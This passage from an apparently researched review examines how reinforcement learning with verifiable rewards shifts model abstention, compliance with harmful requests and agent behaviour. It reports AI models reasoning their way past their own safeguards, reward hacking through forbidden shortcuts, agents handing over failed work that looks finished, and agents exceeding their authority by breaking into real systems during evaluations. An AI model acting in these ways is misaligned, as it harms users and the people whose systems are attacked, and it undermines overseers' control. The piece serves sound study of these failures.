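This arithmetic applies to questions that have an answer. If a question has no answer and abstaining earns nothing, every response gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from it. Unanswerable questions are therefore out-of-distribution for ordinary RLVR. When RLVR makes a model answer them more often, the change must have generalized from answerable questions, where answering "I don't know" always meant missing a possible reward.

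### How far abstention falls

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this change in four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used PPO to train the models on about 40,000 competition problems, and told them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. After RL, the other three models refused at most 1% of these problems, and all four refused between 1% and 16% of factual questions without a known answer.

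For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, false acceptance on the word problems rose from 70% to 92%. Because the check was already loose, the relative falls in refusals sound dramatic (more than 80% in some cases, according to Shi and colleagues). The test counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format as a refusal, so a model that explained what was wrong with the question without using the phrase counted as having answered.

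*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested one model at three stages of the Tülu training recipe: after supervised training, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and after RLVR on maths problems and instructions that a program can check. Comparing stages of one model isolates the effect of RLVR better than comparing different models. The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined fell at the RLVR stage.

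Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call the tendency "attempt inflation". They compared models on factual questions. In the table, accuracy covers only the questions that all the compared models attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Counts are comparable only within a model family because the number of questions differs between families.

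| Family | Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
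| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (RL) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Imitation reduced the number of unattempted questions about as much as RL did, so attempt inflation isn't specific to RL. But the imitating models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL, so they may have copied a tendency that RL produced. Some of the drop could also come from better formatting, because the researchers counted a question as not attempted whenever they couldn't extract an answer.

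A model that knows more should answer more questions, so an increase in attempts doesn't always mean that its check has loosened. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than V3 on the questions both attempted, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. This explanation doesn't fit the Qwen models, which attempted far more questions after reasoning training but were no more accurate on the ones they attempted both before and after it.

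### Paying for abstention

Shi and colleagues reversed most of the damage by changing the training data. They made 10% of the problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%, while its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 90% to 85%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, but it learned to refuse reliably when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

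The reward also sets a threshold for giving up. Let u be the probability, given what the model can tell about a question, that it has no answer. Abstaining earns u on average, and attempting earns (1 − u)q, so abstaining pays when

u > q/(1 + q)

To maximize this reward, the model should give up on a problem it would solve half the time if the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 33%. For a problem it would solve a tenth of the time, the threshold is 9%. The reward therefore encourages a model to treat hard problems as unanswerable. The results only partly fit this, because accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on one small set of competition problems but by only one or two points on a harder set.

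Training on unanswerable maths also raised refusals on factual questions, from 9% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. However, all the answerable questions in their tests came from maths and physics, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to abstain declined 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57.0% before the fine-tuning. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones, whereas every model without such fine-tuning attempted at least 78.7%. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, those figures give a d′ of about 1.1 after fine-tuning and at least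 1.0 before it. Fine-tuning therefore raised the model's threshold for answering substantially, while any gain in its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones was small.

How often a model refuses depends on the size of the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A designer can also make refusals harder to fake by rewarding the model for naming the missing information as well as for abstaining. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model in *Abstain-R1*. The model abstained more often on unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

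When reasoning models answer questions that lack necessary information, they often seem to have noticed that it was missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the developers trained the models in different ways and the gap would widen even if only the answers improved. The models' reasoning is more telling. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of it, but often carried on for much longer and answered anyway.

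Tsvilodub and colleagues then ran GRPO on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They rewarded correct responses, including correct decisions to abstain, and penalized reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes another intervention that made reasoning models abstain more, with little change in accuracy on answerable questions. Both results suggest that the models could already detect many unanswerable questions but didn't abstain.

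### Harmful requests

A model can usually carry out a harmful request, so it has to decide whether it should. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested 313 harmful prompts on nine reasoning models trained on harmless subjects such as maths and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts before this training and to 60–95% after it. In 20–60% of the harmful answers given after training, the model had reasoned its way past its own safeguards, for instance by assuming a harmless purpose that the user had never mentioned.

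The s1.1 models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason by imitation, UniReason and Nemotron through RL alone, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning through both. The behavior therefore also occurs in models trained with RL, but Yong and Bach looked for its cause mainly in s1.1-7B, which was trained by imitation. They used the model's hidden states to estimate how harmful it judged a request to be. The estimate fell after the model wrote a sentence excusing the request, and it barely changed when they had the model write a different sentence instead.

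When asked directly, three of the reasoning models still classified 95–99% of the prompts as unsafe. Because all the prompts were unsafe, a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%, so the test can't measure how well the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It does show that they hadn't come to regard these requests as safe in general, so their decisions to help no longer matched their judgments of harm.

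Adding 50 safety examples to the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B brought its refusal rate back above 95%, and the model kept its scores in maths and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for the request, so the model seems to have become less willing to act on such excuses. The main text doesn't report whether it also refused harmless requests more often. The researchers also didn't try the remedy on a model trained only with RL.

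Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, conclude that RLVR leaves safety intact. They compared six RLVR models and two imitation-trained models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average score fell by 0.019 after RLVR and rose by 0.828 after imitation training. The share of answers that a classifier judged harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 percentage points after imitation training.

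The models' results diverge, which the RLVR average does not show. The next table combines the paper's results for the five collections, weighting each collection by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
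| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

All of the average improvement comes from two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answered most of the harmful prompts before this training. In the other four runs, harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. The increase for the 32B model is about three times its standard error, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it, but it comes from a single training run. The data therefore suggest a slight loss of safety in models that already refused most harmful requests. RLVR still reduced the 32B model's safety far less than imitation did.

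Cho and colleagues also prove that RLVR preserves safety if, for each prompt, a response's success is statistically independent of its safety. Harmful requests meet this condition because they have no answer for the external checker to confirm, so every response earns the same reward and the reward doesn't favour compliance. But the proof treats each prompt separately, as if training on one couldn't affect another. Models began to answer unanswerable questions even though those also give no signal under the usual reward.

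The two studies agree on imitation, and both found s1.1-32B unsafe. They differ on RL, for which they tested different models. Yong and Bach's RL-only models were a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Cho and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The amount of training may matter too. Cho and colleagues stopped training their own models early, and these models learned little. On a set of 500 maths problems, RLVR raised the 32B model's accuracy from 81.6% to 82.2%, while s1.1-32B scored 91.6%. A model that changes so little at maths has less opportunity to change in other ways.

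The tests differed as well. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it reached the second level of a five-level scale, whereas Cho and colleagues used a classifier designed to detect unambiguous harm. Running both tests on the same models before and after RL training would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in tests.

### Agents that keep going

An agent must repeatedly decide whether to continue, change course or declare the task finished. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, part of the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of RL on this behavior can depend heavily on the training tasks. They applied the same RL procedure to the same 8-billion-parameter model with different data. The agent's use of self-correcting phrases rose by 81% (from 0.63 to 1.14 per attempt) after training on programming puzzles, and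 fell by 59% (from 19.7 to 8.0) after training on a set of freelance tasks.

Both runs began from the same model, but their starting values differ by a factor of about 30, so the two comparisons seem to come from different test tasks. That could account for some of the contrast. Self-correcting phrases also don't show how many wrong steps the agent accepted. Still, the result is evidence against any general claim that RL makes agents question themselves either more or less.

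The run on programming puzzles offers a better clue about acceptance. The agent's success rate on held-out software tasks rose from 19% to 33%, but among attempts that ended without an error or timeout, the share that succeeded fell from 65% to 54%. These figures imply that attempts that ended this way but still failed rose from about 10% to 28% of all attempts.

Raoof and colleagues explain that RL enabled the agent to finish harder tasks on which it would previously have run out of time. That could plausibly explain the lower success rate among finished attempts without a looser check. But it also means users would receive more wrong work that looks finished. To find out whether false acceptance rose, researchers would need to know how often the agent considered a faulty solution and rejected it.

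Some writers on AI safety conjecture that training a model on tasks it mostly fails teaches it to act desperately. Developers have a reason to use such tasks, because a model learns most from tasks at the limit of its ability. These writers cite Anthropic research that found an internal pattern resembling desperation when a model repeatedly failed the same tests, and linked the pattern to cheating on them. If the rare successes occur while the pattern is active, RL might reinforce the pattern along with whatever shortcut led to the reward. The writers propose training on easier tasks to avoid this.

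Part of this argument does not assume that the model is desperate. If legitimate work succeeds with probability q and a forbidden shortcut always earns the reward, taking the shortcut raises the average reward by 1 − q. The gain is 0.20 on a task the model usually solves (q = 0.80) and 0.98 on one it almost never solves (q = 0.02). GRPO also gives a single success among 64 attempts an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1.7 for a success on a task the model solves a quarter of the time.

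Hard tasks could have the opposite effect on ordinary self-checking, though, because according to the base-rate argument, a model that often makes mistakes has more reason to check its steps strictly. Testing the conjecture therefore requires an experiment that varies only the difficulty of the training tasks and counts how often the agent exceeds its limits. No such experiment appears to have been published.

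In 2026, developers reported several incidents in which agents exceeded their authority. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. No published measurement appears to link these incidents to looser self-checking. Establishing a link would require comparing how the same model judged its permission to act before and after RL, and distinguishing a low threshold for acting from a factual mistake, such as taking a real system for part of the test.
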